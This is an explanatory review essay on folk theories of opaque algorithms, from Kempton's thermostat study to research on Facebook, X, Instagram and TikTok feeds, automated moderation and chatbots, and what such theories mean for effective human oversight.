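# Folk theories of opaque algorithms and what they mean for human oversight

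## What folk theories are and why opaque systems invite them

A folk theory is an informal explanation of how a system works, which a person uses to predict what the system will do and to decide how to act. It may be true, partly true or false. People hold folk theories about illness, the weather and household appliances, and since the 2010s researchers have collected the ones people hold about algorithms. Social media feeds, automated moderation and chatbots invite such theories because they are opaque, meaning that users cannot inspect the rules they follow. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) describes a hypothetical queer woman who has not come out to her family and uses Facebook to find a local queer community and to keep in touch with relatives. She believes that Facebook works out what a post is about and shows it to people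 who have liked similar things, so she adds tags and keywords to her queer posts that she expects will keep them away from her family. This works for a month, until Facebook changes something, and little on the screen shows her why it stopped working.

Folk theories also matter for the safety of AI systems. Human oversight means monitoring an AI system and intervening to make harm less likely or less severe. To intervene sensibly, people need some idea of how the system behaves, and when they cannot look inside it, a folk theory is often the only idea they have.

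### The term and its neighbours

The term "folk theory" came to the study of technology from anthropology and cognitive science. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, the anthropologist Kempton (1986) called such theories "folk" because a social group shares them and people pick them up from everyday experience or from one another. He called them "theories" because they use abstractions that cover many similar situations, yield predictions and guide behaviour. Kempton contrasted them with institutionalized theories, which specialists use and learn from scientific literature or controlled experiments.

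Researchers in human–computer interaction later adopted the term without agreeing on what it covers. In *The Algorithm and the User*, DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018) compare four definitions, all of which treat folk theories as informal knowledge. One requires a causal explanation, another requires only that the understanding did not come directly from formal instruction, and a third limits folk theories to those held by "non-professionals".

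Limiting the term "folk theory" to the beliefs of non-experts is hard to defend. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the sophistication of the person giving it, so a researcher can hold both a technical account and an informal one. Lin's example is the phrase "stochastic parrots", which began as shorthand for a broad critique of large language models and became a folk theory once people reused it as a complete account of what such models are. By the same reasoning, an engineer who built one part of a ranking system may have only a folk theory of the rest.

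A folk theory does not need to specify a full mechanism, as DeVito points out, and one person can hold two contradictory theories for a long time. Kempton conceded that the word "theory" may suggest more coherence than people's beliefs have.

Many writers use "folk theory" and "mental model" interchangeably, but a folk theory can be less detailed. A mental model is a person's picture of a system that lets them predict what it will do with a given input. Someone who thinks that a platform favours large accounts has a folk theory, but may not be able to predict from it how widely a particular post will spread.

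A superstition is an action that a person repeats because they believe it causes a result that it does not affect. It may be based on an elaborate folk theory or only on a lucky coincidence. A workaround is an action that people take, based on a folk theory, to get past or influence a system, and unlike a superstition it may succeed.

The "algorithmic imaginary" is broader than any of these. Bucher (2016) coined the term in *The algorithmic imaginary* for the ways people imagine, perceive and experience algorithms and for what those imaginings make possible, and stated that it does not mean a false belief. Over nine months, Bucher searched Twitter for remarks about Facebook's algorithm, wrote to 47 of the people who made them and questioned the 25 who agreed. One of them, a 23-year-old student called Kayla in the article, had posted about being single and short of money and had looked at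 nursery decorations for a baby shower gift. Facebook then suggested dating apps and pregnancy apps to her together. Kayla knew that the site tracked her, so her explanation was sound as far as it went, but she was struck by how it felt to have a machine classify her that way.

A folk theory is the explanatory part of this experience. The imaginary also includes moods and expectations about how an algorithm ought to behave. Bucher argues that the imaginary helps shape the algorithm itself, which is plausible for any system that learns from clicks, since people's beliefs about the system influence some of their clicks. The study covered only twenty-five people, all of whom had already tweeted about the algorithm, so it cannot show how common any of these reactions is.

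### Kempton's thermostat

The best-known demonstration that a false theory can be useful to the person who holds it concerns home heating. Kempton chose to study the thermostat because people adjust it often, hardly anyone learns about it at school, and operating it only involves turning one dial. Kempton drew on interviews with 30 Michigan households about energy in general and on eight longer interviews, with 12 people, about comfort and thermostats. Kempton then compared these accounts with hourly thermostat settings that Princeton University researchers had recorded over two years in 26 New Jersey townhouses.

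Two theories of the thermostat emerged. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. The furnace runs at a constant rate, so turning the dial past the desired temperature makes it run longer but doesn't heat the room faster. In the valve theory, the dial controls the flow of heat as a tap controls water, so a higher setting heats the room faster. Engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct and the valve theory wrong.

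A well-educated man in his thirties, whom Kempton calls Bill, gave the fullest version of the valve theory. Bill compared the dial to a car's accelerator. When he came in cold, he might turn it up high to get a lot of hot air quickly, then turn it down. He thought the person at the dial kept the temperature steady by matching the heat coming in to the heat escaping. Yet he sometimes set the dial to the final temperature and waited, just as a believer in the feedback theory would, because he felt that cranking it up was sinful.

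Behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence of what a person believes, which limits what the New Jersey records can prove. In one house the residents changed the setting when they woke, went out or came home. In another they changed it at least once an hour whenever somebody seemed to be awake, which fits a valve theory. Kempton had no interviews with either household, and acknowledged that a family quarrel over the temperature could produce the same pattern. A later study, *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, followed radiator settings in 47 flats for 12 months and sorted the households by how often they made adjustments. In about a quarter of the flats the residents rarely or never adjusted the controls, which is compatible with either theory.

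Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. The figure rests on small samples. Two of the 12 people in the longer interviews held the whole theory, and at least three held part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 houses, 62% of the residents said a cold house would warm up sooner with the thermostat turned all the way up. Among 43 students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have turned the dial past the temperature they wanted, depending on which questions came first.

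Kempton then compared what each theory leads people to do.

| Situation | Valve theory | Feedback theory | Which serves the household better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold weather outside | Turn the dial up | Leave it alone | Valve: in many houses the outlying rooms do get colder |
| Entering a cold house | Set it high, then turn it back | Set the final temperature and wait | Valve, for comfort: walls and clothes are still cold when the air is warm |
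| Going to bed | Turn it down to save fuel | Some see no point in turning it down, thinking that reheating cancels the saving | Valve: a lower setting does save fuel |
| An ordinary day | Keep adjusting | Leave it alone | Feedback: less effort, and no high setting left on by mistake |

People who think of a thermostat as a valve are right that a higher setting burns more fuel, so they correctly conclude that turning it down at night saves fuel. But they are wrong about the reason, which is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls and roof. One woman told Kempton that her husband disagreed with her about the savings, arguing that reheating all the objects in the house would use more fuel than leaving the setting alone. He understood correctly that the thermostat is a switch, but he had no theory of heat loss and so reached the wrong conclusion about the whole system.

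Experts still have a reason to prefer the feedback theory, because a learner can develop it into the full engineering account by adding detail but would have to abandon the valve theory. This matters to people who design or repair thermostats, and much less to people who only want to keep warm. Kempton compared the consequences of the two theories by argument and did not measure the comfort or fuel bills of the people who hold them. Kempton considered it unresolved whether the public would benefit from switching to the feedback theory.

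The valve theory is tolerable because it correctly predicts that a higher setting means more heat, and because its mistakes do little harm. It also persists. During the interview Bill worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace came on by itself at night, but seven months later he said he had probably gone back to his old habits. Unlike a thermostat, the systems described next change while their users misunderstand them.

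### How feeds, moderation and chatbots work

Feed ranking is the automatic choice and ordering of the posts a user sees. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the social network X, formerly Twitter, assembles its main timeline. The system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from accounts the user does not. Models predict how the user will react to each one. Filters take out posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last step mixes the survivors with advertisements. The order depends on a score, which Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write as

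S = Σ wₖpₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k and wₖ is the weight that X gives to that reaction. In the version of the code that X published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose that post A has a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 10% of a like, while post B has 0.1%, 5% and 30%. Counting only these reactions, A scores 0.33 and B about 0.21, so A comes first. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0. With the other two weights held as they were, A falls to 0.16, B stays above 0.20, and the order reverses although neither post has changed. The user sees the finished list. The rejected candidates, the predictions and the weights stay out of sight, and so do other people's feeds, with which a user might compare their own.

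Automated content moderation applies a platform's rules to posts and accounts without a person reading each one. Typically a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, examines a post and attaches labels to it, such as spam or violence. Other code turns the labels into an action: removing the post, putting a warning on it, or demoting it so that fewer people see it. X's language model, Grok, now supplies some of the labels on that platform. Bekavac and Mayer found the step that attaches Grok's annotations to a post, but the published code does not include the prompts or the model behind them. The author of a demoted post may see only a low view count. A dull post, a change in the ranking weights, and a shadowban (a reduction in the reach of a person's posts that the platform does not tell them about) could each produce the same low count.

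A chatbot composes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In Lin's working model, the product first assembles a text from the user's prompt, the conversation so far, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), and any documents or stored details it has fetched. The language model takes this text and returns a probability for each possible next token. A decoding rule then picks one, often by a weighted random draw, and the cycle repeats with the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the likelier tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on two attempts, and a user who changed the wording in between may credit the new wording for a difference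 caused by the random draw. Users ordinarily cannot see the system prompt, the temperature, the filters that may block or replace a reply, or which stored details went into the text.

### Where the opacity comes from

Companies keep much of this secret on purpose, but disclosure removes only part of the difficulty. X voluntarily published its code, and Bekavac and Mayer audited a release of about 615,000 lines. Working backwards from the finished timeline, they noted every point where running code depended on something missing from the release. They found 13 such gaps, including missing models, lists of labels and configuration values. The components that decide which posts X filters and how it ranks them were among the hardest to inspect. Even when a rule is visible, outsiders may not know how strongly X applies it. For example, the code multiplies the score of posts from accounts that the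 viewer does not follow by a default factor of 0.75, but X can override that number in the live system. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

Even readers who know how to program can misread the release. It retains code from 2023 that the newer system never calls, including 36 references to parameters that can be mistaken for gaps in the live system. Bloggers have searched the release for ways to reach a wider audience, and their advice is also a folk theory, even though it draws on source code. According to Bekavac and Mayer, they relied mostly on introductory files and isolated snippets.

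These systems would be complex even if they were fully disclosed. Li and Gao report that the network that made the predictions in X's 2023 system took in several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement. A rule like "posts with pictures do better" cannot summarize that network faithfully. Personalization makes the system even harder to understand, because what one user learns by experiment may not hold for another.

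Opaque systems also change. LinkedIn replaced the model that ranks its feed with one built on the transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new model had served most of the feed's traffic for more than three months. In tests against the old model, it raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments or reshares by 3.52%. Differences of that size are valuable to a company but very hard for a member to notice. Some firms announce more than others. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) reported that X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised to publish the recommendation code every four weeks with notes on what had changed. A user who does not read such notes has to infer a change from its effects.

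### What human oversight requires

Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, but that requirement leaves open what makes oversight worthwhile. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk and calls oversight effective, or "meaningful", to the extent that it does so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise judges oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. By this standard, someone who approves every output and cannot prevent any harm does not provide effective oversight.

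Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. Someone whose only control is a broken stop button lacks it. The second is epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. An overseer of driverless vehicles whose attention drifts because nothing ever happens has lost it. The fourth is having intentions that fit the role. A racist who supervises a university's admissions software could have power, knowledge and self-control and use them to make its decisions worse.

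The knowledge condition matters most here. It covers what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts it in much the same terms. Neither work requires perfect knowledge. Sterz and colleagues accept that an overseer may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, provided they know enough to achieve their objective. They leave "enough" vague on purpose because what counts as enough differs between, for example, a factory robot and an admissions tool, and they do not say how much a given setting requires.

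Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for signs of trouble. The signs have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Interpretation depends partly on prior beliefs, including the overseer's theory of the system. For example, a radiologist who believes that a diagnostic program fails only on blurred scans will examine those scans closely and may accept a mistake on a sharp one.

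Three kinds of people might rely on a folk theory when overseeing an algorithm. One is the user, who decides whether to believe a chatbot's answer or how to keep unwanted posts out of a feed. Users can seldom change more than their own experience, but they do have some power over that. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling.

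An assigned overseer has the job of monitoring a system and the means to correct, override or stop it. Gaube and colleagues hold that oversight in the full sense requires such an assignment. They treat user and overseer as roles that one person can hold at the same time, as when a radiologist works with a diagnostic program and also reports its errors.

The public watching a company includes users acting together, journalists, researchers and regulators. Its power is mostly indirect, through complaint, publicity and law. The Digital Services Act gives it some information. Platforms must disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, and vetted researchers can apply for non-public data. Neither this public nor the ordinary user fits the strict definition of an overseer, but both can make harm less likely, and both need to know something about the system to do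 so.

In each role, people use a folk theory in place of the knowledge that the second condition requires. Kempton's householders show that a folk theory need not be true to be useful, though the husband who saw no saving in a lower setting had a true theory and still went wrong. The householders wanted comfort, however, and could feel within the hour whether they had it. Someone overseeing an algorithm is looking for faults that may be rare, may harm somebody else and may not show on the screen. When is a folk theory good enough for finding such faults?

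## What interviews and surveys show people believe about feeds

People who do not know that an algorithm chooses their posts will not look for faults in it, and in the early 2010s many Facebook users did not know. Facebook's News Feed, launched in 2006, looked like a running list of everything a user's friends and followed pages had posted, but it showed each user only a selection. *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) examined which users had noticed.

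### Users who did not know about the filter

The researchers recruited 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, aiming for a rough match with the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and social class. They asked each participant to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted something all her friends could see, and then asked whether the post would appear in the participant's own feed. Twenty-five (62.5%) thought it would. They assumed that every post reached them, and that if they missed one, they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

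The percentage is dated and imprecise. The 40 participants were not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would only narrow the true share to between about 47% and 76%.

Of the 15 people who knew about the filter, 12 had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others. Seven had reasoned that there was too much on Facebook to show it all, and three had heard about the filter from other people or the news. Those who knew visited Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with about seven for those who didn't. All 15 posted, and all had tried at least one setting that adjusts the feed. The 15 included all seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group, where they could see how many people each post had reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference to whether people knew. Eslami and colleagues concluded that people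 discover the algorithm by using the site actively, not just by looking at its output. But the same pattern would arise if people who already suspected a filter went looking for the settings.

The researchers then used their tool, FeedVis, to show participants what Facebook had left out of their feeds. FeedVis collected up to a week of posts by a participant's friends and showed them in two columns, one with everything the friends had posted and the other with only what Facebook had put in the feed. A second view listed friends who were "rarely shown" (at most 10% of their posts appeared in the feed), "sometimes shown" (about half) and "mostly shown" (at least 90%).

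The length of the full column astonished 15 of the 25 people who had not known about the filter. Eleven realized they had misjudged friends whose posts they never saw. Most had assumed these friends did not post, and one thought a friend with family troubles had closed her account. Others had taken the silence personally. The woman whose remark gave the paper its title had decided that she and a friend were not close, and some participants believed friends had dropped them over politics.

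These were folk theories too, but they attributed the missing posts to a friend's actions rather than to the software. Such a theory keeps a fault hidden, because a user who thinks a friend has stopped posting has no reason to complain to Facebook.

Nineteen of the 40 participants were unhappy or angry about posts they had missed, and nine said that Facebook had no business choosing for them. But by the end 21 had come to appreciate the filter, after seeing that much of the hidden material was birthday greetings and comments between friends. When the researchers let participants rearrange the results, they moved only 17% of a sample of posts between "shown" and "hidden", but moved 43% of their friends to a different category. Several were upset to find a brother or another relative outside the "mostly shown" list.

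Two to six months later, the researchers e-mailed everyone, and 30 people replied. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before the study, and six were less satisfied. Twenty-one said they had begun to influence what they saw. Thirteen had used the feed's settings for the first time, mostly to put the newest posts first. Ten had changed how they dealt with friends, for example by choosing their likes more carefully or by visiting a friend's page so that the friend would reappear in the feed. One person felt less snubbed when their own posts drew no response, because they now knew that many friends had never seen them. The woman who had misjudged her friendship stopped using Facebook.

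Eslami and colleagues report that knowing about the algorithm strengthened people's sense of control. It is unclear whether people actually gained control, because the researchers had no comparison group, relied on self-reported behaviour, and did not check whether liking posts more carefully changed anyone's feed.

### Ten theories and an interface with seams

Participants talked aloud as they explored FeedVis about why some posts had appeared and others had not. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016) presents ten folk theories drawn from interviews with 40 Facebook users. The Quartz news article *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* describes each theory, usually in a participant's words.

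| Theory | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Personal Engagement | The more you interact with a friend, the more of that friend's posts you see |
| Global Popularity | The more likes and comments a post collects, the more people see it |
| Format | The type of post affects its reach; one participant believed that plain text travelled further than a photo or video |
| Narcissus | You see more from people who resemble you, such as members of the same rugby club |
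| Original Content | A photo you upload yourself reaches more people than one you reshare from another page |
| Control Panel | If you hide a post or change a setting, similar posts stop appearing |
| Loud and Quiet Friends | People who post constantly can fill a feed and bury what others have posted |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook perceives things about you, such as your politics, and chooses posts to suit; nobody can know how |
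| Fresh Blood | New friends appear more often |
| Randomness | Facebook shows some fraction of a friend's posts, picked by chance |

When the researchers asked participants how they would change their own feeds, they drew on only two of the ten folk theories, Personal Engagement and Control Panel. Both connect the feed to something the user can do, whereas believing that Facebook favours new friends or picks posts at random doesn't help someone who wants to see more of a cousin's posts. Eight participants couldn't think of any way to make the changes the researchers proposed. One of them, asked how to bring a cousin's post into her feed, said she would do whatever Facebook told her to do if it gave her instructions.

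The paper takes its title from a participant who liked posts and then hid them, to acknowledge a friend without hearing about the subject all the time. If both popular theories are true, liking a post should bring more from that friend and hiding it should bring less, so the participant had no way to predict the combined effect.

FeedVis has seams, visible hints that disclose part of what an algorithm is doing. Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues found that people with such hints could develop theories quickly, and that their plans depended on those theories. Eslamimehdiabadi, the lead researcher on both Facebook papers, adds in the dissertation *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems* (2019) that users of opaque systems try to create their own seams when the interface offers none.

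A theory formed quickly may not be a good one. FeedVis showed which posts Facebook had left out, but not why. Suppose a participant finds a rugby teammate in the "mostly shown" list. They became friends on Facebook last month, and the participant likes most of the teammate's posts. The Fresh Blood, Narcissus and Personal Engagement theories all explain this equally well. To tell them apart, the participant would have to change one thing at a time, for instance by not liking the teammate's posts for a few weeks, and hope that Facebook changed nothing else.

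### How theories form and how easily they change

Most people never see a tool like FeedVis, so they form their theories from whatever information they come across. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) is based on interviews with 28 people aged 19 to 25 in and around an American university. Twelve talked about Facebook, ten about Instagram and six about Twitter. The interviewer made a card for every factor that a participant thought might decide who saw their posts, then asked the participant to arrange the cards into a model of the platform. The participant then received extra cards, with factors from earlier research, and could revise the model.

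Eighty-nine percent of participants drew on what the researchers call endogenous information, meaning evidence from the platform itself. Much of it came from noticing patterns. A student on exchange from Singapore ruled out location as a factor on Instagram because posts by friends in the United States did not appear ahead of posts by friends at home. Some participants looked for clues in the site's design. One saw a button for refusing similar content and concluded that Facebook must take account of what a post is about, because otherwise the button would have no purpose.

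Exogenous information comes from outside the platform, mostly from friends, partners and the press. Half of the participants combined it with their own observations. One woman had noticed at school that strangers' posts appeared in her feed after a friend had commented on them. She was not confident that likes and comments mattered until her boyfriend, who had read it on Reddit, told her so. She did not know how the writer on Reddit had found out, and nothing in the interview indicates that her boyfriend did.

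The few people who relied only on information from outside the platform all scored below the overall average on a test of internet skills, while those who relied only on the platform itself all scored above it. Friends and relatives had often helped the less skilled, for instance by pointing out lax privacy settings. Both groups were so small that the pattern needs further research.

Earlier studies tended to record theories about single factors, such as "comments decide what I see". In these interviews, people combined many factors and filled the gaps with guesses about the company's motives. Drawing only partly on what she had observed, one participant believed that Instagram put celebrities first because they brought in money, rewarded people who posted after a long silence, and matched users who had checked in at the same places.

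DeVito and colleagues judged 60.7% of the theories to be malleable and 28.6% to be rigid, and could not classify the rest. One person tripled the number of factors in their model after getting the extra cards. Another stated a theory as fact, then called it a guess when the interviewer pressed. People with rigid theories ignored the extra cards or put them at the bottom, and one rejected every card, saying they trusted their own observations.

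The finding that most theories change readily calls for some caution. Handing someone a card that reads "location" suggests that location might matter, even if the interviewer has explained, as these interviewers did, that there are no wrong answers. Rearranging cards also takes little effort. DeVito and colleagues did not follow up to see whether the revised theories lasted. Kempton's Bill also improved his theory during an interview, and that improvement probably did not last.

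The rigid theories are more worrying for anyone who hopes users will notice faults. People who held them tended to rely on the platform for evidence and to extrapolate from it with little outside influence. Even users who watch a feed closely get a biased sample of evidence, because they cannot see the posts it leaves out. The Facebook users who believed their friends had gone quiet were also trusting what the feed showed them.

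### Theories of a feed that nobody had used

In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would soon rank tweets by their relevance to each user instead of showing them in chronological order. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), in *Algorithms ruin everything*, describe the report as false and say that Twitter did not make the change. They collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the protest, in which people explained an algorithm without being asked to by a researcher.

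The team coded 10,050 of the tweets by hand and trained software to classify the rest, which gave broadly similar results. In the hand-coded set, 68% of tweets were hostile to the change and fewer than 1% welcomed it. Many people named something they could lose, such as the ability to follow a match or an earthquake as it happened.

Only 2,321 of the hand-coded tweets (23%) expressed a folk theory, and most of these theories lacked detail. In 778 tweets, users described the algorithm as an outside force that would do something unspecified to the timeline. In another 713, they defined it only as the opposite of chronological order, and in 113 they expected it to work just as another platform did. The remaining 717 tweets gave some basis for the ranking: the popularity of a tweet or account (270), whatever Twitter wanted people to see (266), or what the system thought the user would like (181).

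Calling all of these "folk theories" stretches the term. DeVito and colleagues deliberately included opinions about an algorithm's consequences as well as ideas about how it works, so the complaint in their title counts as a theory. If a theory must name at least one criterion the system uses to rank posts, the count falls to 717 tweets, about 7% of those they coded by hand. But tweets are short, and people who wrote only that they were angry may have had a detailed theory in mind.

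Nobody had used the rumoured timeline, so people based these theories on Facebook, which many of them disliked, and on their beliefs about what a company in need of money would do. Relying on such sources is hard to avoid when a system is new or has just changed.

Tweets with more specific theories tended to contain more specific complaints. For example, among tweets that called the change a cash grab and also expressed a theory, 69% expressed the theory that the algorithm would show people what Twitter wanted them to see. DeVito and colleagues suggest that a more detailed understanding may help people object in ways a company can act on. The data support this only weakly, because the coders took the theory and the complaint from the same short text, and a single claim, such as that Twitter is doing it for the money, can supply both.

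### Larger samples

Interviews with a few dozen people can uncover folk theories but can't reliably show how many people hold them. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) used much larger samples. They first collected metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and for Twitter in a study of 3,375 people. In a second study, of 1,547 people, they grouped the metaphors into underlying theories using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds items people tend to respond to in similar ways. They repeated the analysis in a third study, of 1,597 people, and examined what the metaphors in each group had in common. They identified four theories for the two platforms: the rational assistant, the unwanted observer, the transparent platform and the corporate black box.

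These four theories differ in kind from Eslami's ten. "The more you like, the more you see" is a claim about cause and effect that a user can act on. Someone who thinks of the News Feed as a corporate black box has expressed distrust, but we can't tell from the metaphor whether they expect the button for hiding a post to work. We may learn more from metaphors about whether people would look for a fault than about where they would look, since people have less reason to check up on an assistant than on an unwanted observer. Each of the four theories is a factor, meaning a pattern in people's answers rather than a group of users, so one person may see the same feed as both helpful and intrusive.

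Researchers in Germany took a different route from interviews to numbers. They interviewed 30 internet users and identified five folk theories about algorithms online:

- economic orientation, in which algorithms serve a company's revenue
- personal interaction, in which the user's own activity determines what appears
- popularity, in which what many people like gets shown more
- categorization, in which the system sorts users into types
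- algorithmic thinking, in which the algorithms of different platforms are connected and communicate with one another.

The researchers then wrote 19 statements that expressed these theories, keeping close to the interviewees' own explanations. They put the statements to 331 members of a commercial online panel, with quotas for age, gender and education that matched the German population. Four of the theories were widespread, but algorithmic thinking was not.

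The German researchers think algorithmic thinking failed to spread because it rests on inaccurate assumptions about what algorithms can do. Inaccuracy is unlikely to be the whole reason, since the valve theory of the thermostat is also false but is common. Another explanation is that algorithmic thinking was rare to begin with, and the survey correctly showed this. A handful of articulate interviewees can establish a theory in an interview study, which only needs to show that somebody holds it.

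The four successes call for similar caution. Agreeing with a sentence on a screen is easier than coming up with the idea, and many people may endorse "algorithms show what is popular" without ever having used it to decide anything. The survey measured how many people find a theory plausible, which is probably more than the number who act on it.

### Instagram and users outside the West

By the mid-2020s, researchers seldom had to tell interviewees that an algorithm existed, and instead asked what they thought it was doing to them. Ytre-Arne and Moe's (2020) influential scheme contains five folk theories of this kind. People see algorithms as confining, because they narrow what a person encounters; practical, because they help sort through too much material; reductive, because they rely on a crude picture of people; intangible, because they are hard to grasp; and exploitative, because they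 turn personal data into profit.

Prenga and Horneber (2025), in *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm*, applied this scheme to 20 active Instagram users of various ages and nationalities. They found all five theories and added three. In the controllable theory, users believe they can influence or manage their algorithm. In the representative theory, a feed reflects its owner's interests and identity, so people use it as a clue to what someone else is like. In the influential theory, the algorithm shapes what users think and do.

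Prenga and Horneber argue that highly personalized platforms need theories that a scheme for media in general does not provide. Some of their additions are newer than others. The controllable theory is close to what Facebook users believed in 2016 when they planned to change their feeds through likes and settings. The representative theory is newer. Facebook users in 2015 had drawn conclusions about friends from the posts they did not see, whereas these Instagram users draw conclusions about a person from what an algorithm shows that person. Both groups treat the output of a ranking system as evidence about people. The reappearance of the five older theories is mild confirmation at best, because researchers who begin with a set of categories are likely to find material that fits them.

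Nearly all the samples so far come from the United States and Europe. In *They have my kundli*, Pranav Malhotra of the University of Michigan reports interviews with 30 Indian social media users, mostly upper-middle-class residents of Delhi. Malhotra avoided the word "algorithm" until the last set of questions, but most participants used it before then. Several said that older people, the less educated or "the masses" knew nothing about algorithms, and Malhotra argues that familiarity with them is a mark of status in this group.

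Most of these users held the Personal Engagement theory. Some added that their friends' activity affected their feeds, and one woman worried that her searches would surface in other people's. Many thought that information about what they did elsewhere reached Instagram, including their Google searches and their private messages on WhatsApp, which has the same owner. Some believed that the app listened to their conversations. Malhotra likens these beliefs to the algorithmic thinking theory, which had found little support in the German survey. The comparison is loose, because a company can pass data between its own apps without their algorithms communicating with each other, and a person could easily believe that the first happens but not the second.

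Some participants drew on Indian culture to explain their feeds. One said that Instagram could predict what she wanted because it had her *kundli*, the birth chart that Vedic astrologers use. A few held that users are responsible for their own feeds, and one of them attributed this view to karma, the idea that a person's actions shape what happens to them. Malhotra also connects the theory about friends' activity to Indian culture's emphasis on interdependence. This connection is less certain, because the American woman whose boyfriend consulted Reddit had noticed the same effect of friends' comments years earlier, and nobody has explained her theory by American culture. Showing that Indians hold the theory more often would require comparable interviews in both countries.

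Participants disagreed about how much control they had over their feeds. One young man thought users had none, a few people thought they had complete control, and most thought users and the algorithm each had some. Those who tried to steer their feeds lingered on posts they wanted more of, skipped others and used Instagram's "not interested" button. One man complained that the unwanted posts kept coming anyway. He had checked his theory against the results and found that it failed, but he could not tell whether the button did nothing, did too little or was outweighed by some other signal.

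### Common beliefs and true beliefs

Over a decade and across several platforms, people have repeatedly told researchers that their own activity shapes their feeds and that popular posts spread further. Many people probably hold these theories, but no study here provides a dependable figure for how many. Interviewers look for variety, and DeVito and colleagues stopped recruiting once new conversations produced no new themes. This is a sensible way to find the range of beliefs, but not to measure how common each one is, so a figure such as 60.7% malleable describes only 17 young people near one university. A theory's absence from a transcript doesn't show that the person doesn't hold it, because they may not have thought to mention it. Someone who has never wondered about the feed may also invent an explanation on the spot because a researcher asked for one.

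Agreement among users also does not show that they are right. People who use the same site see the same buttons, read the same advice and can make the same mistake. The interviewers could not correct them, and when participants asked DeVito's team whether their ideas were accurate, the team said it did not know. One participant, for example, believed that plain text reached more people than pictures did. This may have been true of Facebook at the time, or the text posts may have been funnier. Finding out would require pairs of posts that differ only in format and a count of the people who saw each post.

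## What creators and moderated users believe, and the workarounds they adopt

People who earn money from their posts have more reason than most to find out what decides their reach. The Markup's *Shadow Bans, Dopamine Hits, and Viral Videos* (2021) describes Mason McClellan, a first-semester college student who gained a million TikTok followers within days of posting his first videos. He was earning roughly $500 a week from the account until a sudden downturn in January. How a creator in that position needs to respond depends on the cause, because they would need to make better videos if theirs have grown dull, try new tactics if the ranking has changed, or appeal if the platform has imposed a penalty.

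### Why moderation invites its own theories

Posts compete for attention under a ranking system, and most get little. A post may also get little attention because a human or automated moderator has ruled against it. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, American Philosophical Association, 2025) defines "hidden moderation" as a platform limiting a post's spread, without telling the author, because it considers the post undesirable or close to breaking a rule. The definition excludes posts that spread poorly because ranking models predict few reactions to them.

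Deleting a post leaves a gap and usually a notice. In *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, Gillespie (2022) observes that reducing a post's reach leaves no such trace, and that a post has no "normal" reach to compare it with. A post's reach depends on who sees it early, what else people are posting and what is in the news. Reductions also compound, because people who don't see a post today can't share it tomorrow. Gillespie thinks this uncertainty partly explains why so many users suspect hidden interference, and cites Myers West's 2018 study of how users interpret moderation.

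Sometimes a post loses reach for reasons unrelated to its content. In January 2026 some political creators on TikTok believed the platform was throttling them. TikTok blamed a power outage at an American data centre, and Reason (2026) noted that National Football League posts and a video of someone talking about being ill had reportedly shown zero views too.

The Reynolds Journalism Institute points out that creators cannot appeal a penalty they do not know about. The Sun Journal describes a political creator called Fodor who had to guess what Instagram's limits were because it never flagged any of her individual posts. For other users, a wrong guess about who will see a post can lead to harassment.

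### What moderated users think is happening

Many of their theories concern who they are as well as what they post. Karizat and colleagues (2021), who studied 15 TikTok users, describe a theory that the feed filters out people with marginalized identities. The theory doesn't specify how this happens. TikTok might have a rule against certain posts, or its models might have learned from past clicks that most viewers skip them. A creator would see low numbers either way, but a moderator could lift the restriction on appeal only if it came from a rule.

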